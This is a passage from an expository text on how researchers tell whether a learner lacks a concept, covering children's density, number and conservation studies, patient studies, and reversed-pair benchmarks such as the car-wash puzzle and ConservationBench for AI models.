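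Interviews with some of the children suggested why they might take so long to separate weight from density. Three-quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said that a piece of polystyrene foam weighs nothing, often because it didn't feel like anything. Three-quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it must weigh a tiny bit, because everything weighs something. If weight is just how heavy a thing feels, "steel is heavy" is a remark about steel objects, much like "tables are heavy". A child has little use for a separate concept of density until they think of weight as a property of the material itself, down to the smallest piece.

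### What a score of three out of six shows

Suppose a child gets three of six conflict items right. The child may follow the proxy and be right now and then by accident, may have a blended concept that can produce either answer, or may have the target concept and lapse occasionally. If p is the chance of a right answer on each item, the chance of exactly three right answers is:

20 × p³ × (1 − p)³

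There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six answers are right. The probability of this score is about 0.002 for a child who follows the proxy (p = 5%), 0.31 for a child with a blended concept (p = 50%), and 0.015 for a child who only lapses (p = 90%). These numbers are *likelihoods*, which measure how well each explanation predicts the score. The score is about 21 times as likely under a blended concept as under occasional lapses, and nearly 150 times as likely as under the proxy.

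The likelihoods depend heavily on the three percentages, which researchers have to choose before looking at the score. If a child who understands density gets only 70% of the items right, because the blocks are hard to judge, the likelihood for lapses rises to 0.19, and a score of three is less than twice as likely with a blended concept as with lapses. The probability that the child is in a given state depends on how common the state is as well as on the likelihood. With the original percentages, if lapsing children were 21 times as common as children with blended concepts, a score of three would leave the two states about equally probable.

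The formula also assumes that every item is equally hard and that one answer doesn't affect another. Neither is quite true of the steel and aluminium blocks. There were six conflict items, counting two from a follow-up task in which the child held a block of each metal and said which was steel. But those two reused the same four blocks, and the order of the blocks made some items easier than others. Also, a child who sorts by weight with a cut-off at 300 grams gets half of the sorting items right every time, rather than having a 50% chance on each.

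A child who guesses also has a 50% chance of getting each conflict item wrong, so those items alone can't distinguish guessing from a blended concept. Ordinary items can, because a child who is guessing would get about half of those wrong too. In the sorting task, children made few errors on the ordinary blocks, which suggests they weren't guessing.

### Number words and the signs of a missing concept

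Carey argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) that children sometimes have to build concepts that their earlier ones can't express. She expects a child who lacks such a concept to perform at the same level on many different tasks that need it, to find it hard to learn, and at first to interpret new words and lessons using the old concepts.

Her clearest example is counting. Middle-class American children can recite the number words and point to objects one by one soon after they turn two, but they take another year and a half to two years to learn how counting tells them the number of things. They first learn what "one" means and take the other number words to mean something like "some". They learn "two" seven to nine months later, then "three", then "four". Researchers call these children *subset-knowers* because they know the meanings of only some of the number words they can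 recite. Then the children work out how counting gives the number, and they can use it for all the words in their list.

Carey's evidence that something is missing before that point comes from comparing tasks. A child who knows only "one" and "two" can't hand over five toys when asked, can't estimate how many things are in a larger set, and can't say which number results from adding one more to it. These tasks make different demands on attention, memory and speech. If one of those demands were keeping children from using a concept they already had, they should fail the tasks where that demand is heavy and pass the others. Instead, according to Carey, children who succeed at one task succeed at all of them, and a child who seems to know only "two" on one task seems to know only "two" on the others.

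The missing concept here is an exact number such as seven. Carey thinks that infants can keep track of three or four objects and can compare larger amounts approximately, but that neither ability is enough to tell ten from eleven. This complicates the question of whether a child who fails Piaget's counter task "has number", because a three-year-old might see that one row has more and still have no concept of exactly seven.

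Children show the same signs with fractions at a later age. Carey reports that half of the American high-school students who take the SAT, a university entrance test, don't understand fractions and decimals. Younger pupils interpret them as if counting numbers were the only numbers. How a child orders fractions predicts whether they think there are numbers between 0 and 1, and whether they expect repeated halving to end at 0.

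It can be hard to notice that a child has interpreted a word through an old concept. Carey claimed that preschoolers have a different concept of a baby animal than adults do. She recounts that the psychologist Barbara Dosher doubted this and asked her own four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said they did, and that dogs, cows and cats have babies too. When Dosher asked about worms, he thought for a long time and said that worms have short worms. To him, a baby was a small, helpless creature that needed a bigger one to look after it, so a short worm, which can do everything a long one can, was not a baby. If Dosher had not asked about worms, she would have concluded that he had the adult concept.

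The number-word stages are less tidy than Carey first described. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, her reply to critics, she accepts new evidence that some subset-knowers understand that words later in the list stand for larger numbers, so they know something about words they can't yet use correctly. She maintains that only children who have worked out counting understand that each word stands for exactly one more than the word before.

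### Objections to Carey's theory

Carey calls the process that closes such a gap *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A child first learns "one, two, three, four, five" as a string of sounds, with no more meaning than "a, b, c". The words are placeholders that acquire meanings later. After slowly learning what the first few mean, the child notices that each word means one more object than the word before it, and concludes that the same is true of the rest of the list.

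In a commentary published with Carey's précis, Lance Rips and Susan Hespos argue that this explanation contradicts her claim. If a child can compute the new concepts from the old ones, the same computation should translate between them, so the old concepts could express the new ones. Carey replies that the child is building a new language. "Je suis heureux" can be translated into English because English already has words for being happy, but a child with one blended concept of heaviness has no concepts that could express "density is weight divided by volume".

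Rips and Hespos also point out that learning a new fact usually leaves a concept unchanged. Someone who finds out that daisies cause hay fever doesn't get a new concept of daisy. Carey's theory needs to separate changes in belief like this one from changes in the concept itself, and they doubt that it can. She answers that only a small part of what people believe about a thing determines which concept they have, and that the concept also depends on links to the thing. But she agrees that a full theory would have to explain how these beliefs and links fit together.

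This objection matters for diagnosis because it concerns the difference between a blended concept and two concepts joined by a false belief. But we can interpret the experiments on size and weight without settling it. Children who chose the wrong piece of steel when they couldn't lift it still answered most questions about weight correctly when they could lift it, which is hard to explain unless they had a separate concept of weight.

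Gopnik (2011), in *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change*, thinks no such gaps are needed. She argues that children consider many abstract hypotheses from infancy and change how much they believe each one as evidence comes in. In her view, the same process can eventually take them from one general theory to another without relying on language or placeholders. Carey objects that this explains how children choose between hypotheses, but not where they get the concepts to state them. A child who wonders whether an unfamiliar word means "animal", "dog" or "dalmatian" must already have all three concepts. Carey accepts that a learner may gain a new concept by inferring a hidden cause from evidence, but says nobody has shown this for concepts such as heat or whole numbers.

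Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can acquire wholly new concepts, but argue that this is often easy. A person who sees an unfamiliar kind of animal may fill in a ready-made mental template with its appearance and assume that others of its kind share the same hidden nature. Someone could form the concept of a new ritual just by collecting facts about it. Carey accepts this but says her theory is about harder cases, such as learning what a quark is without already having any idea of subatomic particles.

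If Margolis and Laurence are right, speed of learning is a poor sign of whether a concept was missing. A child who has never heard of tigers lacks the concept but may acquire it in a minute, so quick improvement after teaching doesn't prove that the child already had the concept. Slow learning is ambiguous too, because, as Carey notes, children may simply not have come across the right examples.

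### Lost knowledge and failed access in patients

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with people who once had a concept. Carey mentions patients with Alzheimer's disease who say, like many preschoolers, that cars and the sun are alive. These patients may have lost the concept of living things, or they may still have it but be unable to use it when asked.

In 1979 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed a way to tell whether a patient has lost a piece of knowledge or still has it but can't always access it. A patient who has lost the knowledge of what a camel is should fail with camels every time, while one who still has it should sometimes succeed. *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* describes variable performance as their sign of an access problem.

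Later researchers found patients who roughly fit the two descriptions. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (2015) compares people with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of what things are, with people who have damage to the brain systems that control the use of such knowledge. Patients in the second group respond inconsistently to the same item, across tasks and even within one task, and cues help them considerably. *The semantic storage loss score* (2020) measures how much cues help. The examiner asks a patient to name pictures, gives the first two sounds of any name the patient missed, and counts how many the patient then recalls. People who have lost the knowledge gain little from the sounds.

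A patient can lose some concepts and also have trouble accessing others. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* reports on three patients who failed on the same items when naming them and when matching them by meaning, which suggests they had lost those concepts. They still knew other items, but got far fewer of them right when the items appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300. The researchers took this as a sign of poor access.

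Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza argued that every rule for classifying patients in this way depends on a theory of how the brain stores and retrieves knowledge, and they found the evidence for the distinction weak. The rule could misclassify patients. If damage permanently blocked access to a piece of knowledge, the patient would fail with it every time, although the knowledge was intact. A patient who had lost half of what they knew about camels might recognise a camel in one picture and not in another.

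The children's mixed answers about the steel and aluminium blocks can also be explained in two ways. Smith and colleagues attribute them to a blended concept. By Warrington and Shallice's rule, mixed answers would suggest that the children had a sound concept of density but couldn't always access it, and a recent comparison seems to have helped them much as a cue would. The errors about weight are harder to explain this way, because a child who merely failed to think of density would have no reason to call the smaller, denser cylinder the heavier one. The case for a blended concept therefore depends heavily on whether those few errors came from the concept or from the size-weight illusion.

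## Training studies with children

Hearing the first two sounds of a name helps patients who still know the name more than patients who have lost it. Experimenters use similar reasoning in training studies with children. They find children who fail a task, give them some practice or a short lesson, and test them again. If directing a child's attention for a few minutes is enough for the child to pass a wide range of tasks, and the child still passes them weeks later, the child probably had the concept already. If the child learns slowly, improves only on the practised problems and keeps going back to the old mistakes, the concept was probably missing. For the same reason, Carey counts difficulty of learning as a sign of a missing concept.

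Gelman and Baillargeon base the first half of this inference on Piaget's own theory. Piaget held that people learn by fitting new information into mental structures they already have, so a child with no relevant structure should gain nothing from a lesson. His followers predicted that children on the verge of passing conservation tasks would gain more from training than children who failed them completely. Gelman and Baillargeon argue that, by the same reasoning, if preschoolers do gain from training, they must already have at least part of the structure, though it is harder to say how large a part.

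Until the early 1960s, psychologists commonly claimed that training had no effect on conservation. By the late 1970s, several reviews had concluded the opposite, because researchers had found methods that worked. The earlier failures were therefore poor evidence that children lacked the concept.

### What a training study has to measure

Both the amount and the content of training matter. Telling a child to look carefully gives little information, telling the child which answers are right gives more, and explaining the rule gives the most. A child who improves after hearing the rule may have learned it from the explanation.

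The experimenter also needs tasks that the child hasn't practised, to measure *transfer*. A child who has learned only how to respond to rows of counters should do no better than before with clay or water. Researchers often describe transfer as near or remote, but *All Other Things Being Equal* (Chen and Klahr, 1999) points out that nobody has defined a unit for this distance. Testing again after weeks or months shows whether the improvement lasts. Asking children to explain their answers gives some idea of how they reached them.

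A stricter test is whether a child will defend a right answer against apparent evidence that it is wrong. In 1961 the Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund used a balance to teach children that changing the shape of a piece of clay doesn't change its weight. He then secretly removed some clay, so that the balance tipped. The children he had taught gave up their new belief, while about half of those who had come to it on their own kept it and looked for another explanation, such as a lost piece of clay. This test may be too strict, though, because the trained children had learned about weight from the balance, so it was reasonable for them to change their minds when it gave a different result.

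### Gelman's training in number and length

In 1969 Rochel Gelman trained five-year-olds who had failed conservation tests of number, length, liquid and clay. She showed each child three rows of chips and asked which two had the same number, or which two had different numbers, and then told the child whether the answer was right. Other problems used sticks and asked about length. There were 32 problems, half about number and half about length, with six trials in each. A number problem went as follows:

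1. On the first trial, the two rows with the same number were also the same length and lined up with each other. The third row had a different number of chips, and its ends were out of line. A child could answer correctly by number or by appearance.
2. On the next four trials, the child watched Gelman rearrange one or two of the rows so that their appearance now favoured a wrong answer. These were conflict items.
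3. On the last trial, Gelman removed the misleading cues to see whether the child could judge number without them.

The children quickly reached a steady level of success. On the conservation tests that followed, they answered almost every question about number and length correctly and could justify their answers. They also gave correct answers and explanations on most trials with liquid and clay, which Gelman had not used in training. The improvement was still there two to three weeks later.

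Gelman designed the training to draw children's attention to number and away from appearance, and at first she thought it worked that way. She later considered an explanation closer to Piaget's, in which the feedback made children notice a conflict between what they saw and what they knew about quantity. Both explanations require the children to have had some idea of quantity before the training, since otherwise they would have had nothing to attend to and no conflict to notice.

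But each child had 192 trials with feedback, 128 of them on conflict items, which gave them plenty of opportunity to learn that moving things around doesn't affect the answer. That rule also works for clay and water, so the transfer to those materials shows that the children learned or already knew something general, but not which. Standard conservation tests can't settle this either, because a child can pass them by repeating the answer given before the change.

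A much shorter procedure gives better evidence that children already understand something about quantity. In 1978 Gold gave 29 children aged about five and a half eight practice trials. The rows were arranged as if one had been spread out, or as if unequal rows had ended up the same length. The children counted each row and then said whether the numbers were the same. A comparison group of 19 saw the same rows but didn't have to count them.

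Afterwards, 22 of the 29 children who had counted passed one standard number test and 20 passed another. When Gold tested them again six weeks later, 22 passed on number, 20 on beads and 19 on liquid, and the scores were slightly higher after 14 weeks. No child in the comparison group passed any test at any time.

The practice could have taught the children to count, but counting doesn't help with liquid. Nobody spread out a row during practice, so the children couldn't have learned from it that spreading out a row leaves the number unchanged. Gold thought they had simply reinterpreted the experimenter's question. If so, many of them had originally failed because they misunderstood the question, rather than because they couldn't resist a misleading length.

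Gelman tried a similar procedure with three- and four-year-olds in 1982. The children counted rows of three or four items, then took conservation tests with up to ten items. To Gelman's surprise, the brief practice helped with the larger rows as well as the small ones.

### Siegler's trial-by-trial study

Tests before and after training show how much a child has improved but not what happened in between. Siegler and Crowley (1991), in *The microgenetic method*, recommend observing each child at short intervals throughout the period of change and analysing the answers trial by trial. In *Microgenetic Analyses of Learning* (2004), Siegler notes that the psychologists Heinz Werner and Lev Vygotsky thought short-term learning was a miniature version of development over years. Piaget, by contrast, thought the two were very different.

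Robert Siegler used this method in *How does change occur* (1995), a study of five-year-olds who had not yet mastered number conservation. All the children found out after each problem whether they had answered correctly. One group received only this feedback. A second group also explained their own answers, and a third had to explain how the experimenter knew the right answer. The third group learned the most.

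Every group received the same feedback, so the children who explained the experimenter's answer got no extra facts. Their added benefit must have come from what they worked out for themselves. They had to justify the right answer, whereas children explaining their own answers often had to justify a wrong one. A child might work out conservation for the first time while looking for a reason for the right answer, so the benefit doesn't show that the children already understood it.

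Siegler's records also show that children replaced wrong strategies with right ones gradually. A child might answer one problem by length, count the objects in the next, and say in another that the experimenter had only moved them. Children who had found a good strategy still went back to length at times. Siegler describes development as "overlapping waves", in which some strategies become more common as others fade. According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, children who come up with several strategies, even wrong ones, often learn more than children who use only one or two, even when those are correct.

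Relapses are therefore weaker evidence of a missing concept than they seem. A child who answers by number on Monday and by length on Tuesday has probably not lost the concept overnight. It is also risky to label a child a "conserver" or "nonconserver" after a few problems, because the child may have more than one way of answering and the test may bring out the wrong one.

Explaining answers can also help children use a method more widely without improving their understanding of it. Rittle-Johnson (2006) compared children who did and didn't explain answers while learning a correct procedure. Explaining helped them apply what they had learned to new problems, with or without direct instruction. But it didn't produce greater gains on a separate measure of conceptual knowledge, so success on new problems alone may not show that a child has the concept.

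### The Genevan objection and Brainerd's reply

Piaget and his colleagues in Geneva doubted that this kind of training gives children a real understanding of conservation. Piaget distinguished development, a spontaneous process that changes how a child thinks in general, from learning, which an experimenter or teacher provokes. He wrote that learning is "limited to a single problem, or to a single structure". *Learning Development and Education* gives the example of a child who learns that a ball of clay keeps its weight but doesn't understand why and can't apply the rule to other objects. Rewarding a child for right answers might produce this result.

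In their own training experiments, Bärbel Inhelder and her colleagues found that the lower a child's starting level, the more any gain tended to stay confined to the particular problem. They took this as evidence that children can learn only what their stage of development allows. However, if learning were gradual and there were no stages, children closer to passing would also be expected to gain more.

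Charles Brainerd, a critic of Piaget's theory, argued in 1973 that psychologists should judge whether children have a concept by their answers, without also requiring good explanations. A young child may understand a concept but lack the words to explain it, so requiring an explanation would make some concepts appear to be missing when they aren't. In a 1977 review, he argued that the training experiments didn't support the claim that a child's stage limits what the child can learn.

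Accepting answers alone makes it easier to mistake a trained response for understanding, so Brainerd's standard needs good tests of transfer. Some experiments report wide transfer. In *Role of measurement operations in the acquisition of conservation*, Bearison (1969) taught 17 kindergartners, all of whom had failed conservation tests, to measure liquid in separate units and count the units. They improved on conservation of liquid, and also of area, mass, number and length. Their explanations resembled those of 17 children who had come to understand conservation without training. Both results make it unlikely that the trained children had only memorised a response to one problem.

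Children can also learn conservation from each other. Botvin and Murray (1975) worked with first-graders who failed conservation tests of mass, weight, amount and number. Some of them discussed the problems in groups that included three children who had passed, and each group had to agree on an answer. Others just watched the experimenter test another group. Both the children who joined discussions and those who watched improved greatly on mass and weight, and also on number and length.

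The newly successful children weren't just repeating what they had heard. They more often said that nobody had added or taken anything away, while the children who had originally passed tended to explain that a change in one dimension made up for a change in another, or that someone could reverse the change. Gelman and Baillargeon doubt that watching alone could work so quickly unless the children already understood something about quantity. That is plausible, but the children had also seen others give the right answer to several problems, which could be enough for them to learn a general rule.

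### When a short lesson teaches something new

Chen and Klahr studied how children design fair experiments, a skill that few young schoolchildren use without help. To find out whether a spring's length affects how far it stretches, you need to hang the same weight on two springs that differ only in length. If one spring is also thicker, you can't tell which difference mattered.

The 87 children in the study averaged about eight years old in the youngest of three school grades and nearly ten in the oldest. They designed experiments with springs, ramps and objects sinking in water, starting with one kind of apparatus and using the other two on a second day. One group of 30 received an explanation, with examples, of why an experiment should change only one thing. An experimenter also asked them why they had set up each comparison as they had, and whether they could "tell for sure" from the result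 what had made a difference. Another 30 answered the same questions without the explanation, and the remaining 27 received neither the explanation nor the questions.

The children who received both the explanation and the questions learned to design fair experiments and applied the method to other apparatus. Questions without an explanation didn't improve the children's experiments or their conclusions. Seven months later, Chen and Klahr gave a written test in which children judged whether experiments on five new subjects were fair. The older children were better at applying what they had learned to these problems.

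The results from the group that only answered questions make it doubtful that the children understood fair experiments from the start, though quick learning and broad transfer would suggest that they did. Chen and Klahr had thought the older children might have some unspoken knowledge of the method that questions alone could bring out. The questions drew attention to the weakness in a bad experiment, but children apparently needed the explanation to do better.

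Children can also learn this skill without an explanation by repeatedly working on problems that require it, although they are unlikely to make much progress in a single session (Kuhn and Dean, 2005). Because the speed of learning depends partly on the lesson, the same children could seem to lack the concept after one session of unguided practice, but to have had it all along after a short explanation.

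A ten-minute lesson about evolution is an even clearer case of quick learning. In *Children's Ability to Learn Evolutionary Explanations for Biological Adaptation* (2016), Shtulman, Neal and Lindquist tested 96 children aged 4 to 12 and 30 university students. They first asked how two animals had acquired particular traits, such as how pandas came to have thumbs when their ancestors had none. Then they showed each participant a picture book with two explanations based on natural selection.

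One was about green birds called Guinea turacos, whose ancestors were grey. By chance, a few turacos hatched with green feathers. They were harder for hawks and snakes to find, so they lived longer and had more chicks, which were also green. After many years, green birds had replaced the grey ones. Participants then explained the traits of two new animals, and the researchers counted how many of the five principles in the lesson they mentioned: variation, differences in survival, differences in reproduction, inheritance and change in the population.

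Children aged four to six learned little, but those aged seven to twelve learned the principles at about the same rate as the adults. The older children probably didn't already have a concept of natural selection that they weren't using, since even many adults think that evolution changes every member of a species in the direction it needs. Yet after ten minutes, these children could use the new explanation for animals they hadn't seen in the lesson.

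This experiment doesn't show whether the learning lasted, because the final questions came straight after the lesson. An earlier study by Kelemen and colleagues (2014) retested children after three months. They read a story about invented elephant-like animals to children aged five to eight and then asked about other species. Before the story, about 10% of the five- and six-year-olds and 40% of the seven- and eight-year-olds could at least explain that some animals survive better than others because of their traits. Afterwards these figures rose to 40% and 90% and stayed there for three months. However, few children could explain how such differences change a population over many generations. The interviewers also asked up to ten questions, some of which may have helped the children towards an answer, whereas Shtulman and colleagues asked only one question about each trait.

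### Known parts and strong habits

A child may learn a new concept quickly because the parts are already familiar. A seven-year-old may well know that chicks resemble their parents and that a bird that gets eaten can't have more chicks. The turaco story combines these facts into an explanation the child hadn't thought of. Training in conservation might do something similar. The children Piaget tested knew that nobody had added a bead, and training could have helped them see that this was enough to answer the question.

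Some evidence suggests that children who fail conservation tests have some of the understanding they need to pass. Schonfeld (1990), in *The Child's Understanding of Correspondence Relations*, gave children aged four to seven tasks on comparing quantities, including some on how a row's length relates to the spacing of its items. Children who failed the conservation test did better than chance on some of these tasks. But performance on the comparison tasks was related to performance on the conservation test, so the children who failed it may have had more to learn than where to direct their attention.

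Quick improvement is strong evidence that a child already had the concept only if children who lack it would be unlikely to improve so quickly. Suppose that after brief training, 80% of children who have the concept improve, and 10% of those who lack it do. Improvement is then eight times as likely for a child who has the concept. If a better lesson helps 60% of the children who lack it, and the 80% figure stays the same, improvement is only about 1.3 times as likely. Gold's eight counting trials seem closer to the first case, because they contained so little information about conservation. The turaco story is closer to the second, because it contained the whole explanation.

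Slow learning is similarly ambiguous because an old habit may still determine someone's answers after they have learned a better one. In the experiment with coloured shapes that Houdé and Borst describe, adults kept making the same mistake after the logic was explained to them, although practice in resisting the obvious answer helped. Shtulman and colleagues also found that old ideas persisted alongside new ones. After the evolution lesson, participants of all ages still gave explanations based on need, growth or creation nearly as often as before, even the university students, who had all taken biology at school.

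## Paired tests with opposite answers for AI models

If the number never changes in a conservation test, a learner can pass by always giving the same answer. Tests for AI models often have the same weakness. Researchers compare models using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions, and usually report a single number, the share of questions a model got right. A model can score well without using the concept the questions are about, and two models can reach the same score in different ways.

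In February 2026, a puzzle spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post wrongly recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a right answer would have been ambiguous too. A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it favours driving whatever the question. To tell these apart, we can ask about someone going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Walking is now the better choice, and a model that simply favours driving will get it wrong.

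### The four outcomes of a reversed pair

The two questions form a *reversed pair*, meaning that they have matching wording and setting but opposite correct answers. A model can respond to the pair in four ways.

| Washing the car | Buying a gift card | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The answer depends on whether the car has to be there |
| Drive | Drive | The model favours driving |
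| Walk | Walk | The model goes by distance |
| Walk | Drive | The model is guessing or has misread the questions |

A benchmark that includes only the first question gives full marks to a model that answers "drive" to everything. The pair exposes that habit, but it doesn't show why a model answers "walk" both times. The model may not know that the car has to be there to be washed, or it may know this and still choose based on the distance.

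Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this kind and used human raters to check that the better choice really changed. The two versions differ by only a few words. In one pair, the object is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. They scored each model by its *selectivity*:

selectivity = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is how often the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when it is necessary, and p₂ is how often it does so when it is unnecessary. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that ignores the difference between the versions scores 0, even if it always picks the demanding option and so is right whenever that option is necessary.

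All ten models in this test, which date from 2025 and early 2026, chose the demanding option when it was unnecessary more often than they failed to choose it when it was necessary. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it almost every time it was necessary but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. It ranked first on the necessary cases alone but fourth on the pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, but that score is inflated because their ratings were also used to select the pairs.

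Pairs also help show whether a remedy works. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a larger set of puzzles where the demanding option was necessary, but the model's selectivity on the pairs didn't improve. The prompt may just have made the model more cautious.

For seven openly available models, Li, Zhang and colleagues could measure the preference for walking more precisely, as the log probability of "walk" minus that of "drive". They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the need for the car had controlled the answer, the models would have favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, they found roughly this:

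preference(car wash, distance) ≈ preference(coffee shop, distance) + shift

The shift was towards driving and was about the same size at every distance. Six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to recommending driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. These models seem to add up the distance and the purpose of the trip, much as the bird classifier adds up evidence from the bird and the background. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

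The shift suggests that the need for the car has some effect on the answer, so the model may be misapplying the concept rather than missing it. But a question about washing a car might also make the word "drive" more likely even if the model doesn't infer where the car has to be.

Experiments with prompts give better evidence that models have the relevant knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a prompt called STAR, which makes a model reason through intermediate steps, raised one model's success on the car-wash puzzle from 0% to 85%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials with STAR alone. When STAR was placed inside two longer prompts, the model answered "drive" in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other. "Drive" was always the right answer, so the score alone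 could reflect a bias towards driving. But in all 100 successful trials, the model also mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. It evidently had this knowledge, but the rest of the prompt determined whether it used it.

### Piaget's tasks for vision-language models

*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 112 *vision-language models*, which take in images and text and answer in text, on reversed pairs of Piaget's conservation tasks. Its benchmark, ConservationBench, pairs each of 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same with a matching video in which it changes. There are 48 pairs each for number, length, volume and the size of a piece of playdough.

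In a number video, someone spreads out one of two equal rows of coins. In the matching video, they also add a coin to that row. In a length video, they move a straw, and in the matching video they also extend it. In the matching videos for volume and size, they leave some of the liquid in the first glass or keep some of the playdough in their hand.

Luo and colleagues showed the models between 3 and 16 still frames from each video. They combined five frame counts with three ways of selecting frames and four wordings of the question, which made 60 questions for each of the 384 videos, or 23,040 in total. Each question had three possible answers, such as "the upper row has more", "the lower row has more" and "they are the same".

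In each number pair, a model that always answers "the same" gets exactly one of the two videos right, and so does a model that always picks the longer row.

Six people answered a sample of 864 questions and got 98.35% right. The models' averages ranged from about 20% to 69%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for five of the models.

| | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed | Average | Both videos right |
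|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 43.9 | 69.1 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 45.4 | 60.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 35.8 | 63.7 | 33.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4 | 2.5 | 49.4 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 0.0 |

The small InternVL model did better than Gemini on the unchanged videos and ranked 20th of the 112 models on average accuracy, but it almost never got both videos right. Across all 112 models, those that did well on one half tended to do badly on the other (correlation −0.51), as we would expect if the models differed mainly in how readily they answer "the same".

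### What guessing would score

Luo and colleagues compare the paired scores with 33.3%, and report that only three models beat chance. But 33.3% is the chance of guessing one three-way question correctly. The chance of getting two right with independent guesses is:

1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 ≈ 11.1%

By this standard 27 models beat chance, and GPT-5, which falls just short of 33.3%, does about three times as well as guessing.

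A guesser can do slightly better by favouring "the same". If it gives that answer with probability q and splits the rest equally between the other two answers, its chance of getting both videos right is q(1 − q)/2, which peaks at 12.5% when q is one half. Twenty-five models also beat that score, so the best models were detecting some of the changes, though far less reliably than people. Most of the others, 82 of the 112, got fewer than 10% of the pairs right.

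The top models in the table date from 2025, so these scores may no longer represent what leading models can do.

### Whether the models lost track or lacked the concept

To find out where the preference for "the same" came from, Luo and colleagues retested 62 of the models with every frame replaced by a plain white image. When a model had answered "the same" with the real frames, it did so again 85.7% of the time. When it had given another answer, it switched to "the same" 71% to 76% of the time. With no images at all, models repeated "the same" about 74% of the time and switched to it about 69% of the time.

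The paper's text treats the 85.7% as accuracy on the unchanged videos and contrasts it with about 60% for the real frames. This looks like a mistake, because the two videos in a pair are identical when every frame is white, so the response can't depend on which answer is correct. The table's caption describes the figure as the share of "the same" answers that stayed the same. Still, the models clearly favoured "the same" when shown white frames, and real frames made them less likely to give that answer even when it was right.

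Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' problem is getting information about the objects from the frames and keeping track of it, not a lack of knowledge. But the preference for "the same" is weak evidence of knowledge, because the questions resemble textbook descriptions of Piaget's tasks. A model might have learned that "the same" is the usual answer without understanding why.

They also tested whether the models had misunderstood the question, by giving 12 of them a definition of conservation first. Accuracy was between 68% and 86% on the unchanged videos and between 1% and 13% on the changed ones, so the definition didn't help. But the definition described conservation as understanding that quantities "remain invariant under transformation despite changes in appearance". This wording favors the answer "the same" even more, so the test doesn't rule out a misunderstanding.

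In another test, 12 models read descriptions of the videos without seeing any frames. For number and length, they still favoured "the same". For volume and size, they nearly always answered that the quantity had changed, even when it hadn't. According to an appendix to the paper, the fault is "in physical reasoning itself, not visual processing alone", which doesn't fit well with the main conclusion. If the models' only problem were tracking what they saw, accurate descriptions should have solved it.

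This test also has a weakness, because its descriptions came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose instruction-tuned version got only 22% of the changed videos right. People checked the descriptions, but if one leaves out the extra coin, a model that relies on it can't detect that the number has changed.

Luo and colleagues also took a preliminary look inside one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it wrongly answered "the same", it was more confident than when it correctly detected a change. It also gave the first frame more *attention*, the internal weighting that controls how much the model draws on each part of the input. Luo and colleagues think the model retains the starting scene and fails to update it. That fits their conclusion, but they examined only one model and didn't test whether shifting its attention would change the answer.

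The models may also have had trouble with the simpler task of comparing quantities. Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation Without Understanding More-or-Less*, gave an earlier set of tasks to five models. GPT-4o got 97% right when the images showed someone moving, pouring or reshaping something, but 22% right when it saw a single image of two rows. When it was wrong, it tended to choose the denser row, whereas children tend to choose the longer one.

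The 2024 paper took the 97% score as a sign that models understand conservation. But the quantity never changed in those tasks, so always answering "the same" would have scored 100%. ConservationBench corrects this flaw by including videos in which the quantity changes. However, these videos require noticing a change as small as one extra coin, so a model that understands conservation but counts badly would fail. The paired scores therefore show that most of these models didn't use the concept reliably, but not whether they had it.

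### When a failure counts as a missing concept

CoreCognition, an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, came with a rule for diagnosing missing concepts. It has 1,503 questions about 12 abilities that people develop in childhood or adolescence, such as knowing that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 230 models on it in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*.

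For 45 of these questions, they used a method they call *concept hacking*. They changed the important details in an image so that the same question had the opposite answer, and kept the irrelevant details as they were. They interpreted the results as follows:

| Standard version | Changed version | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | Core deficit |
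| Wrong | Wrong | Core deficit |

The researchers use "core deficit" to mean that the knowledge is absent. They reason that a model that gets only the changed version right got lucky, because its faulty reasoning happens to match the new answer.

A wrong answer on a standard test item doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. One such item shows a bridge that seems to get narrower in the distance because of perspective. A model that goes by appearances will get it wrong, but would be right about a bridge that really does get narrower. Psychologists have disputed for decades the similar conclusion that a four-year-old who judges rows of counters by length lacks the concept of number. A model could also fail the standard item because it misread the image or the question.

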